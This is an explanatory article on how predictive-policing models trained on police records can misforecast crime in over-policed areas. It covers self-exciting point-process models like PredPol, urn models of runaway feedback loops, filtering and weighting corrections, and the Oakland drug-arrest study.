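# How models trained on enforcement records make wrong predictions for over-policed areas

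## Recorded crime and what a model learns from it

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast crime so that police can decide where to send officers or whom to watch. The models learn from past police records, which contain offences that the public reported and offences that officers found themselves. Officers find more offences where they spend more time. If a force has watched one neighbourhood more closely than another for years, its database will contain more offences from the first, even if people offend at the same rate in both. A model trained on this database can then forecast more crime in the first neighbourhood, and a force that follows the forecast will keep sending officers there.

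Recorded crime means the offences that enter an agency's database, not all the offences that people commit. An over-policed area gets more police attention than its share of offending warrants. Whether a district is over-policed therefore depends on how much policing it gets relative to its offending, not on the level of either alone. Over-policed areas are often poor or have many minority residents, so forecast errors can affect the same people who were subject to the earlier enforcement.

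### How an offence becomes a record

A police database mixes two kinds of entry, which Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call reported and discovered incidents. Police record a reported incident because a victim or witness told them about it, for instance in an emergency call. They record a discovered incident because officers were present and found it. The reporting rate of an area is the share of its offences that victims or witnesses report, and the detection rate is the share that officers themselves find. If *N* offences take place in an area in a year, and no offence is both reported and discovered, then the number of records *R* is

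$$R = N \times (r + d)$$

where *r* is the reporting rate and *d* is the detection rate. A given value of *R* can come from many offences and low rates, or from few offences and high ones.

Officials also have to register the event and assign it to a category, and practice differs between offices. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, a study of more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City. They point out that a region with few records may have little crime, or may have residents who seldom go to the authorities, and that the records alone are not enough to tell which. Their method compares each of 1,058 map regions with others that have a similar profile of records and flags the ones that stand out. They offer it as a way to choose places for further inquiry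 and do not treat a flag as evidence of under-reporting.

The reporting rate is the better known of the two because surveys can estimate it. In the United States, the National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, reported or not. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) uses the survey to estimate that police learned of 75% of car thefts, 41% of burglaries, 25% of other household thefts and 48% of violent crimes in 2024. Some victims did not report because they feared reprisal, some because they thought the police would not or could not help, and others because they considered the matter personal or trivial. The figures for rarer offences are rough. Only half of the usual sample answered the standard questionnaire that year, and the estimate for robbery jumped from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024.

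Reporting also varies by place. Wang and Thompson (2025), in *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023*, pooled four years of the survey to get steadier numbers. Police learned of 38% of violent crimes against city residents, 43% of those against suburban residents and 51% of those against rural residents. Property crime followed the same order, at 25%, 33% and 36%. Robbery was an exception, with city residents reporting 63% and suburban residents 49%. An analyst therefore could not correct a city's records by multiplying every count by the same factor, since robbery and assault would need different ones. Wang and Thompson also classify victims by where they live, and a crime may have happened somewhere else. Their three categories are too coarse to compare neighbourhoods within a city, which is the comparison that matters for patrols. Reporting at that scale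 can depend on how residents get on with the police. Moews (2025) notes this source of bias in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, a study of Chicago's crime records.

Even the survey does not give an exact count of *N*. In 2024 the US government gave half the sample an older version of the questionnaire and the other half a newer one. The older version produced an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations for the year. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports an estimate of 8.2 million from the newer version. For car theft, which is fairly clearly defined, the estimates were about 840,000 and 1.19 million.

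No comparable survey exists for the detection rate, which depends on how many officers are in an area, what they look for and how visible the offence is. Drug possession, for example, usually has no victim who would call the police, and a survey of victims leaves it out. For such an offence *r* is close to zero and *d* accounts for nearly every record, so a map of recorded possession largely shows where officers searched. Car theft records come mostly from reports, because most owners report a theft wherever they live. How far a forecast reproduces old patrol patterns therefore depends heavily on which offences its designers include.

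The two rates can also move in opposite directions within one area. Heavy patrols lead police to discover more incidents, but if those patrols damage relations with residents, victims may report fewer crimes. Over-policing therefore does not necessarily inflate the record for every type of crime.

### Forecasting from past records

Police used maps of past crime to direct patrols long before they bought forecasting software. A hotspot is an area with a high recorded or predicted crime rate. According to a figure Moews cites, 90.8% of US police departments have adopted some form of hotspot policing. Place-based predictive policing automates the choice of hotspots with software that divides a city into small cells, forecasts where crime will occur, and gives officers a list of cells to patrol. The best-known American product was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica.

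PredPol's method came from the study of earthquakes, in which a tremor temporarily raises the chance of further tremors nearby. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) found a similar pattern in 5,376 reported burglaries from the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. Burglaries within 200 metres of each other tended to cluster within a few days. One explanation is that burglars return to a house or street whose weaknesses they know. The researchers fitted a self-exciting model, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby.

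The version that Los Angeles police tried out in the field is simpler, and Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give its formula. They divided the city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres. For box *n* at time *t*, the predicted rate of crime is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Lambda (λ) is the predicted rate of events in the box. The base rate, mu (μ), is constant over time but differs from box to box. The sum runs over all earlier recorded crimes in the same box, and $t_n^i$ is the time of the *i*-th of them. Each earlier crime adds an amount that starts at θω and shrinks over time. Theta (θ) is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and omega (ω) sets how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a new burglary would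 raise the predicted rate in its box by 0.02 burglaries a day, and half of that increase would be gone after a week.

The software estimates these quantities from the previous 365 days of police records. It starts with a guess at the parameters and uses it to calculate the probability that each recorded crime was a background event and the probability that some earlier crime triggered it. It then recalculates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the Los Angeles trials, the software did this at 4 a.m. every day, ranked all boxes by predicted rate and marked the top 20 on a map for each patrol shift.

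Both parts of the formula come from police records. Mohler and colleagues estimated the long-term character of a place from the recorded events themselves, not from census data or the locations of bars and other sites that attract crime. If a box had many records in the past year, its base rate, μ, is large. In the 2011 analysis, the fitted model attributed only 13% of burglaries to an earlier burglary and the rest to the base rate. At least for burglary, then, the forecast depends mainly on a long-run average of where police recorded crime before, and any lasting pattern of enforcement will be part of that average.

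Suppose police record only a fraction *q* of the offences in a box. Records then arrive at *q* times the rate of offences, and the model's average forecast for the box will roughly match the rate of records. The formula has no term for *q*, so a box with few offences and a high *q* can have the same recorded history as a box with many offences and a low *q*, and the model will give both the same forecast. Ensign and colleagues point out that PredPol predicts where police will record incidents, which may or may not be where crime happens.

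### Location as a proxy for race and income

The formula does not use race, income or any other personal characteristic. Its forecasts can still follow racial lines in a segregated city, because an address there carries information about race. A variable that carries information about another variable is called a proxy.

*Position* (Saxena, Horn et al., 2024), a paper on fairness between places, traces the American case to housing discrimination. Under redlining, lenders and insurers refused to serve whole neighbourhoods because of the residents' race. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but postcodes in many parts of the country still correlate with race, national origin and income. Wealth alone does not explain the correlation with race. The paper cites research which found that Black families earning 100,000 dollars a year or more tend to live in neighbourhoods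 with the same disadvantages as those of white families earning 30,000 dollars or less.

Designers sometimes leave race out of a model and assume that this makes it fair, an approach that researchers call fairness through unawareness. It fails when other inputs, such as location, act as proxies for race. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid higher car insurance premiums than drivers with the same risk in mostly white ones. Removing location as well can discard information that is relevant to the decision. Place-based policing models cannot leave location out, because their output is a set of locations.

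If a city's officers have concentrated on districts where most residents are Black, the records from those districts are numerous, the model estimates a high μ for them, and most of the boxes listed for tomorrow's patrols fall within them. Residents of those districts will then meet more police than other people do, even though the calculation does not include race. This alone does not prove an error, because an accurate forecast would have the same demographic pattern if offending really were higher there in the same proportion. Showing that the forecast is wrong requires evidence about offending that does not come from the patrols.

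The size and placement of the map cells also affect what an analyst finds. Geographers have known since the 1930s that grouping the same points into larger units, or moving the boundaries, can change the pattern they show. Saxena and colleagues list this among the difficulties of judging fairness between places. Mohler and colleagues chose 150-metre cells because that size matched a city block in one Los Angeles police division, and kept it for every other division and for the English county of Kent. A hotspot that straddles two cells can be left off a list that would include it if the grid began 75 metres further east.

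### Two meanings of overfitting

Critics of predictive policing often say that a model "overfits" to over-policed areas, usually meaning an error that differs from overfitting in the strict statistical sense and has different symptoms.

In the strict sense, a model overfits when it fits chance features of its training data that do not recur in new data. This is more likely with small map cells, because most of them contain very little crime. The 2011 study covered a square of 18 by 18 kilometres, which the researchers divided into 8,100 cells of 200 by 200 metres to test their forecasts. The square had 5,376 burglaries over two years, an average of about two thirds of a burglary per cell. Even if every cell had exactly the same risk, chance alone would give about 240 of them three or more burglaries. A model that followed the raw counts would mark those 240 as hotspots, but over the next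 two years they would on average have no more burglaries than the rest.

Statisticians guard against this by smoothing, which spreads the influence of each record over the surrounding area so that one unlucky street does not dominate its cell. They choose the amount of smoothing by cross-validation, which means repeatedly setting aside part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and checking how well it describes the part set aside. Mohler and colleagues used this method to arrive at a smoothing width of about 300 metres. A width of 130 metres would have captured more of the burglaries of 2005, which they attributed to real differences between neighbouring streets. But they found that width by searching for the one that scored best on 2005, so its score for that year is somewhat too high. The search illustrates how the risk of strict overfitting arises in practice, though the study was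 not designed to measure how many predicted hotspots were flukes.

The standard check for strict overfitting is a held-out test, in which the analyst withholds some data from the same source and compares the trained model's predictions with them. For each day of 2005, the model in the 2011 study used all burglaries up to that day to flag the riskiest cells for the next day. When a tenth of the area was flagged, those cells contained 660 of the year's 2,627 recorded burglaries, about 25%, compared with 547 for an older hotspot-mapping method. Chance clusters would not have produced this result, because they would have disappeared by the next day.

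Critics usually describe a model that has learned a real, stable pattern of enforcement. Officers patrolled certain blocks heavily last year and are doing so again this year, so the records of both years show the same pattern. The resulting error is called label bias, which arises because the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome of interest. The label in the data is whether police recorded a crime in a place, but the user of the forecast wants to know whether someone committed one there.

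A hypothetical example shows why a held-out test misses label bias. Two districts, A and B, each have 1,000 offences a year. Nobody reports any of them, so the records contain only the offences that officers discover. Officers discover 20% of the offences in A, where they patrol heavily, and 5% of those in B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 5% |
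| Records in the first year | 200 | 50 |
| Forecast for the second year | 200 | 50 |
| Records in the second year | 200 | 50 |
| Share of patrols that follows the forecast | 80% | 20% |
| Share of all offences | 50% | 50% |

An analyst who trains a model on the first year and tests it on the second finds no error. Scored as in the burglary study, the model does very well because it marks A as the hotspot, and A contains 200 of the 250 recorded crimes, or 80%. Yet only half of the 2,000 offences happened in A. The test doesn't reveal this distortion because officers collected the test records in the same lopsided way as the training data.

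More data would not help. Over ten years, the chance fluctuations in the two counts would average out, and the analyst would become more certain of the four-to-one ratio. Strict overfitting, by contrast, shrinks as the data grow, and smoothing can reduce it. Smoothing the map until the two districts blended into one would bring this forecast closer to the truth, but only because the districts happen to have the same level of crime.

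The 80 to 20 split also produces the evidence that supports it. Suppose each district's detection rate is proportional to its share of patrols, and the two rates add up to 25%. District A, with four fifths of the patrols, then has a detection rate of 20%, and B, with one fifth, has a rate of 5%, which are the rates the example began with. A force that started with a 60 to 40 split would have rates of 15% and 10% and record 150 and 100 offences, which also match its split. This is a feedback loop, in which predictions decide where data are collected and those data shape the next predictions. Ensign and colleagues prove that, under somewhat different assumptions, the split can drift until one district receives every patrol.

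If victims in both districts also report 40% of offences, and officers find none of these themselves, the records become 600 for A and 450 for B. A forecast based on them splits the patrols 57 to 43. The error is much smaller because most of the records no longer depend on where officers were. If instead victims report 30% of offences in A, where residents distrust the police, and 50% in B, the counts are 500 and 550, and the forecast sends slightly too few patrols to A, the district that officers watch more closely. The direction of the error depends on both the share of offences that officers find and the share that victims report, so knowing only that a district is heavily patrolled is not enough to predict it.

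Patrols can deter crime or uncover more of it in the boxes they visit, so Mohler and colleagues tested their model in Kent without giving its maps to officers. On 58 days, they compared the model's boxes with those chosen by a professional crime analyst, whose maps were also withheld. They ran a similar comparison in one division of Los Angeles, and across the sites the model's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much recorded crime as the analysts' boxes. Withholding the maps kept the forecasts from influencing patrols, but ordinary patrol habits still influenced the records, both in the 365 days of training data and during the test. The comparison is good evidence that the model forecasts recorded crime better than an analyst, but it does not show how well either of them locates offences.

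A held-out test can reveal label bias if the test records were collected differently from the training records. If the force in the example split its patrols equally between the two districts in the second year, officers would record 125 offences in A and 125 in B, and the test would show that the forecast of 200 and 50 was wrong. The other way to detect the bias is to compare the forecast with a source that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of residents.

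### What counts as a wrong prediction

People sometimes disagree about whether a forecast is wrong because some are judging the number of offences it predicts in each district and others are judging the split between districts. The forecast of 200 and 50 is too low in both districts, since each has 1,000 offences. It is closer to the true number in the over-policed district, where it predicts a fifth of the offences instead of a twentieth. A forecast that is too low need not affect how patrols are divided. If officers found 10% of offences in each district, the forecast would be 100 and 100, which is far too low, but patrols would still divide equally.

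A forecast can also get the ranking wrong. If B instead had 3,000 offences and its detection rate stayed at 5%, officers would record 150 offences there and 200 in A. The model would rank A first although B had three times as much crime. Ranking matters a great deal in a system like the one in Los Angeles, which gave officers only the top 20 boxes. A small error near the cut-off can bring a box a daily patrol, but even a large error has no effect if the box stays far down the list.

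A forecast can rank districts correctly and still give them the wrong shares of patrols. Suppose that A has 1,500 offences and B has 1,000. At the original detection rates, police record 300 offences in A and 50 in B. The forecast correctly ranks A first, but it assigns A 86% of the patrols when A has 60% of the offences. A is therefore over-policed even though it has more crime than B.

Whether a region gets the wrong share of police depends on what the right share would be. Ensign and colleagues use the rule that a region's share of the police should equal its share of the crime. Mohler and colleagues aim instead to prevent as much crime as possible with a fixed number of patrol hours, so they send officers to the places with the highest predicted rates. The two rules can lead to quite different patrols, but both require the true rates of offending, so biased records will mislead a force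 that follows either.

Finally, a forecast may be right about future records and wrong about offending, as in the original example. Whether this is a fault depends on how the force uses the forecast. A commander deciding how many officers should be on duty to answer calls needs a forecast of calls, and reported incidents are the correct outcome for that purpose even if many victims don't report crimes. The same forecast is wrong when the commander uses it to judge where people break the law and sends officers to look for more offences in the places it identifies.

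## Mathematical models of patrols that generate their own data

In the example of two districts with equal crime, any split of patrols produced records that matched it, so the force never had a reason to change the split. That example left out chance and differences in crime rates. Ensign and colleagues built a model that includes both to find out where the split ends up after many rounds of patrolling and updating.

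### One officer, two areas and an urn

One model of patrols that generate their own data is a version of the Pólya urn, a process in which each outcome makes the same outcome more likely in future. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if they discover an incident there. The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer patrols A the next day.

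The urn model makes several simplifying assumptions. The force forecasts from a count of incidents alone, without a self-exciting formula like PredPol's, and sends patrols in proportion to the forecast. Crime rates stay constant, and patrols deter nobody. In the simplest version, nobody reports a crime, so every record comes from the officer. The officer also finds crime at its true rate. If an area's crime rate is 10%, one visit in ten produces a record. This last assumption favors the system, since real detection rates differ between areas. It also means that any failure to divide patrols in proportion to crime must come from the feedback loop.

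### When officers find every incident themselves

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of patrols going to A then settles over time at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls, and its average is A's starting share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the final share stays close to the starting one.

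Ensign and colleagues took starting counts from police records in Oakland, California, which listed 609 incidents in area A and 7 in area B. If the two areas had equal crime rates, A's long-run share of patrols from those starting counts would average 98.9% and would rarely differ from that by more than one percentage point. The officer would keep spending almost every day in A, and the records would never show that B has just as much crime. An officer who chose the area by tossing a fair coin would discover that the rates are equal.

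Now suppose that the rates differ. Let *x* be A's share of the records, and let λ with a subscript stand for the crime rate of each area. The probability that the next new record comes from A is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\lambda_A x}{\lambda_A x + \lambda_B (1-x)}$$

If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and patrols start out evenly divided, this probability is 10/21, or 47.6%. That is also A's share of the crime, so a force that stopped updating at that point could divide its patrols correctly. But the urn keeps updating. As A's share of the records falls, fewer patrols go there, and the difference in crime rates reduces A's share of new records again. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually end up in B, however small the difference in rates.

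The proof concerns the limit after infinitely many patrols, and the shares of visits can approach that limit very slowly. In *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, May and Flournoy (2009) worked out the exact speed for a more general urn of this kind. After *n* patrols, the number of visits to the losing area grows in proportion to *n* raised to the power of the lower rate divided by the higher one. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, that power is 10/11, so A's share of visits shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/11}$. Once B dominates, halving A's remaining share takes about 2,048 times as many patrols. In *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of such models, Franchini (2025) notes that records from the losing area keep arriving indefinitely even as its share tends to zero.

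If both areas start with 100 records and chance plays no part, A's share falls from 50% to 40% after about 134,000 patrols, or 368 years at one a day. With rates of 5% and 20%, it falls to 10% after about 11,000 patrols, or 30 years. If instead the area with 609 records has a 10% crime rate and the area with 7 has an 11% rate, the second area in theory eventually gets every patrol, but on the average path the two would not draw level until each had more than 10²² records. For any period that matters to a police force, an area that starts heavily over-policed stays that way, even if it has slightly less crime than the other.

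Forecasting software usually disregards old records, which removes this slowdown. Ensign and colleagues modeled this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The number of balls then levels off, so a new record shifts the forecast as much in the tenth year as in the second. They had no formula for this version and simulated it 1,000 times over 1,000 days, using estimated rates of drug use in Oakland as the true crime rates. Patrols converged on the area with the most crime. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when balls don't disappear.

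May and Flournoy studied the urn because doctors can use it to assign patients in clinical trials. The colours stand for two treatments, and a good response adds balls of the same colour, so more and more patients get the better treatment. The goal is for nearly everyone to get it. Sending nearly all patrols to one area would also suit a police force that wanted only to discover as many incidents as possible, as long as the urn's assumptions held. It is a failure if patrols are supposed to be proportional to crime.

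### Adding reported incidents

Reported incidents come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight $w_d$ and reported incidents a weight $w_r$, with the two weights adding up to one. Write *d* for the rate at which a visiting officer discovers incidents and *r* for the rate at which residents report them. The split stops moving when A's share of the expected new records equals its share of the old ones:

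$$x = \frac{w_d d_A x + w_r r_A}{w_d\,(d_A x + d_B(1-x)) + w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}$$

In their main example, A and B are the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The estimated rates are 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and the model assumes that both discovery and reporting follow them exactly. With equal weights of 0.5, the condition becomes

$$0.435x^2 + 2.82x - 1.845 = 0$$

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *x* = 0.599. The busier area gets 59.9% of patrols, when its share of the crime is 56.7%. This distortion is small: about three patrols in a hundred go to the wrong area. The paper also offers a shortcut formula, but it is a rough approximation that would put the figure at 65%.

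The result depends heavily on the weights. The table applies the same condition to other mixtures and to a second pair of areas, which replaces B with a randomly chosen area that has a rate of 2.36.

| Weight of reported incidents | Patrols to A, rates 3.69 and 2.82 | Patrols to A, rates 3.69 and 2.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (proportionate share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 25% | 65.7% | 73.8% |
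| 10% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Car theft belongs near the top of the table and drug possession near the bottom, so assuming equal weights is optimistic for the Oakland rates, which come from drug offences.

Residents' reports also erase the influence of the starting records in the long run. If the two areas have equal crime and residents report it at the same rate, the only solution to the condition is an even split. Even an urn that started with 609 and 7 balls would eventually reach that split.

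### A correction that discards records

The distortion arises because an incident in A enters the records only if the officer is there, which happens with probability *x*. Ensign and colleagues cancel this factor with a second draw. When the officer discovers an incident, they draw another ball from the urn and add the new record only if the second ball has the other colour. An incident discovered in A therefore survives with probability 1 − *x*, and one discovered in B survives with probability *x*. The chances of adding a ball on a given day become

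$$P(\text{A}) = x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x), \qquad P(\text{B}) = (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates however patrols are currently split, and the urn converges to that ratio.

In the earlier example of two districts, where A had 80% of the patrols, the filter keeps a fifth of A's 200 records and four fifths of B's 50. That leaves 40 records from each district, which matches their equal levels of offending, but discards 170 of the 250 records. At the 609 to 7 split, with equal crime rates, the filter would discard about 98% of records, so the urn would update very slowly at first.

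Inverse-probability weighting makes the same correction without discarding any records. It divides each record by the probability that an officer was there to make it. A's 200 records count as 200/0.8 = 250, and B's 50 records count as 50/0.2 = 250. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and use it when some people were more likely than others to enter a sample. Its weakness is that records from rarely patrolled areas get very large weights. If an area receives 1.1% of the patrols, one incident there counts for about 88, so chance variation on a single day can change the forecast substantially. Neither weighting nor discarding can recover the crime rate of an area that receives no patrols.

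Reported incidents do not depend on where the officer went, so they need a different adjustment instead of the filter. In the area the officer visits, discovered and reported incidents each count at partial weight and together represent the full crime rate. The other area has only reports, so these must count at full weight or the area will look too safe.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's forecasting algorithm without changing the algorithm. On each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a rate for each of two Oakland areas, and a weighted coin toss sent officers to one of them. The researchers ran each version 300 times for one simulated year. When the algorithm trained only on incidents that officers discovered, the unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split between the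 areas. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around that split. When the researchers added reported incidents, the unfiltered version was still wrong, and the filter again appeared to correct it. However, the simulated officers found crime at its true rate, so the simulations tested the filter only on the problem it was designed to correct.

### Unequal detection and reporting

The filter corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for differences in what they find on each visit. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but officers discover an incident on 12% of visits to A, where people offend on the street, and on 10% of visits to B, where they offend indoors. The discovery rate then replaces the crime rate in the formulas. Without the filter, all patrols end up in A. The filter lowers A's share to 54.5%, which is still more than half.

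Unequal reporting causes an error that may run in the opposite direction. If crime and discovery rates are equal in A and B, but residents report 30% of offences in A and 50% in B, the stable split gives A three eighths of the patrols, whatever the weights. Filtering would not remove this error, because it acts only on discovered incidents. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might fail if discovery and reporting do not follow true crime rates. The runaway loop occurs with or without that assumption. It always favours the area with more crime if discovery is accurate, but it can favour the area with less if discovery is unequal.

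### More areas and different patrol rules

The results change little with more than two areas. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs*, analysed the urn with any number of colours, each of which stands for an area here. The area with the highest rate eventually receives nearly all the patrols, while visits to each other area grow at a speed that depends on the ratio of its rate to the highest. If several areas tie for the highest rate, they share the patrols in random proportions that depend on their starting counts. A city with dozens of areas would therefore show both patterns at once.

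The rule for turning forecasts into patrols matters much more. Franchini places Ensign and colleagues' urn in a wider family in which the next record comes from A with probability

$$\pi(x) = \frac{\lambda_A x^q}{\lambda_A x^q + \lambda_B (1-x)^q}$$

The exponent *q* sets how strongly patrols respond to the records, and *q* = 1 gives the original urn. When *q* is below 1, patrols respond less than proportionally, and the split settles at a point where both areas keep a share. If a force divides patrols in proportion to the square root of each area's records (*q* = 0.5), the split settles at the ideal result, with patrols exactly proportional to crime. Once the split settles, records are proportional to patrols times the crime rate. Because the square of patrols is proportional to records, it is also proportional to patrols times the crime rate, and dividing both by patrols shows that patrols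 are proportional to the crime rate. This holds only if all records are discovered incidents and officers find crime at its true rate.

Above 1, a lead by either area reinforces itself until every new record comes from one area. That can be the area with less crime, if it started far enough ahead. A cut-off like the top-20 list in Los Angeles responds far more sharply to a lead than a proportional rule does, so the original urn model may understate the risk of lock-in for police forces that patrol from a ranked list.

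Police may also partly allow for the effect of their own patrols. Hübert and Little (2023), in *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, model a police chief who divides time between two groups and infers their crime rates from the incidents that officers detect. A parameter ν (nu) measures how far the chief overlooks the fact that more policing leads to more detection. At ν = 0 the chief corrects for it fully, and at ν = 1 not at all. In their main example, the chief's share of time for group A settles at

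$$w_A = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho} + \frac{\nu(\rho-1)}{(1-\nu)(1+\rho)}$$

where ρ (rho) is the ratio of A's crime rate to B's, multiplied by any extra taste the chief has for policing A. The first term is the share that a fully informed chief would choose, and the second is the excess caused by the mistake. With ρ = 1.1, a fully informed chief gives A 52.4% of the time. A chief who makes half the correction gives it 57.1%, and one with ν = 0.9 gives it 95.2%. Above about 0.91, the chief gives A as much time as the model allows.

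This largely preserves the result for unequal rates. Even a partial mistake enlarges any existing gap, although the excess remains modest unless the mistake is severe. But when the rates are equal (ρ = 1), any correction by the chief returns the shares to 50% each from any starting point. At least in this example, random lock-in between equal areas therefore requires a force that takes its records entirely at face value. Prejudice also has the same effect in the formula as higher crime. A chief with a 10% stronger taste for catching members of group A ends up with the same excess as one who faces a 10% higher crime rate, and the prejudiced chief sincerely believes that the statistics justify it.

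### Offenders who respond to patrols

If patrols deter crime, each one reduces the crime that would attract the next. In the urn model, all patrols can then end up in B only if B has more crime with every patrol than A has with none. With starting rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, a constant patrol that cut B's crime by just over 9% would prevent this. Suppose that a constant patrol cuts crime by 20% in either area and a part-time patrol cuts it by proportionally less. B then ends up with 71% of the patrols, and officers find an incident on 9.4% of visits to either area. Judged by current crime, B is over-policed, since it gets more patrols than A even though their crime rates are now equal. If the patrols were divided evenly, B would again have more crime than A.

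In *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (Hao, Mily and colleagues, 2026), deterrence prevents permanent lock-in. Burglars move towards attractive houses, and each burglary makes nearby houses more attractive for a while. Police move towards places where recent data show more crime. Their presence makes burglary less likely, but the data reach them late. With a short delay, crime settles at a constant, even level. With a moderate delay, police suppress one hotspot while another forms elsewhere, and areas cycle between too much and too little policing. For one set of parameters, the cycles begin when the delay exceeds about 2.5 times the period over which a burglary raises the risk of further ones.

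Hao and colleagues also compared this arrangement with a force that sets its patrols once and never moves them. Average crime, in the model's own units, was 1.03 with delayed data and 1.2 with fixed patrols. But the police in their model receive accurate data on all burglaries, including those in places no officer visited, so the result concerns deterrence without label bias. It would apply better to crimes that victims nearly always report than to crimes that officers must find. Hübert and Little added deterrence to a model in which police misread their own detections, and report that it does not fundamentally change their argument.

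Offending can also change for reasons unrelated to patrols. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) models an inspector whose target switches unpredictably between high and low risk. Offences can happen only in the high-risk state, and the inspector learns of them only while monitoring. An inspector who uses the data short-sightedly stops monitoring when the target appears safe, and then misses when the risk returns. In the long run, this inspector does no better than one who ignores the data and relies on the average risk.

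The best policy in their model never stops monitoring completely, because monitoring provides useful information. It also lowers offending, since potential offenders know that the inspector has a reason to keep watching. This advantage disappears if offenders can see the same data as the inspector. The model applies to tax audits and building inspections as well as police work, but it has only one target, so it cannot show how to divide patrols between neighbourhoods.

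### Learning about places that officers rarely visit

In a bandit problem, a decision-maker sees results only for the option it chose. It must balance exploitation (choosing what looks best now) against exploration (trying other options to learn about them). *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) classifies predictive policing as a bandit problem, along with lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the wider problem of retraining a model when its decisions determine which outcomes are visible. It shows that minimising error on the visible cases alone can be the wrong objective, so retraining more often on the same kind of data may not help.

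A drawback of deliberate exploration in policing is that it sends officers to places where the current forecast shows little need for them. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, asked whether a force could avoid this. In their model, a force divides many officers among many districts, and each officer can catch one offender a day. The force learns the exact number of crimes in a district only if it sends more officers than there are crimes. Otherwise, it learns only that there were at least as many crimes as officers.

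They proved that a method can learn the crime rates without assigning officers just to gather data, if the force knows the general form of the distribution of daily crimes. A Poisson distribution, for example, describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If a single officer in a district finds a crime on 63% of days, a Poisson distribution implies an average of one crime a day, including those the officer could not catch. The algorithm updates these estimates daily, uses them to divide the officers among districts, and converges to the best allocation that meets its fairness condition. If the force knows nothing about the form of the distribution, any method that guarantees a fair result must at some point concentrate large numbers of officers in each district in turn.

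Elzayn and colleagues' fairness condition requires that a person who commits a crime has roughly the same chance of being caught in every district, which differs from a proportionate split. They tested the algorithm on crimes recorded in Philadelphia from 2006 to 2016. Daily counts in each district were close to a Poisson distribution, and the algorithm converged quickly. The test treated those records as the true amount of crime, so it could not detect any bias already in them.

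## Police records compared with surveys

The Oakland figures in Ensign and colleagues' urn model came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared the drug crimes that Oakland police had recorded with an estimate of drug use based on a health survey. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see where it would have sent patrols. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology companies, calls the study seminal, and critics and defenders of predictive policing still argue over it.

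### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health researchers ask people about their drug use. Each year, interviewers for the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health ask roughly 70,000 people which illegal drugs they have used. If those interviews were spread evenly across the population, fewer than a hundred would take place in Oakland, far too few to map drug use within the city.

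The researchers used a synthetic population, a list of invented residents whose characteristics and home locations match census data. From the 2011 health survey, they estimated the probability that a person had used drugs in the past month, based on age, sex, race and income. They gave each invented resident the matching probability and added up the probabilities in each cell of 150 by 150 metres. For example, a cell with 50 residents at 10% and 100 at 5% would have ten expected drug users.

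In the 2010 police records, drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. Lum and Isaac report that these areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. But estimated drug users lived all over the city. The estimated rate of use was fairly even, and some cells had more users than others mostly because more people lived there. Both the police records and the estimate showed higher numbers along International Boulevard, a main street through Fruitvale.

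The researchers next ran the algorithm for 2011 and counted how many days it flagged each cell. Nearly all of the few cells it flagged were in areas where police had already recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate.

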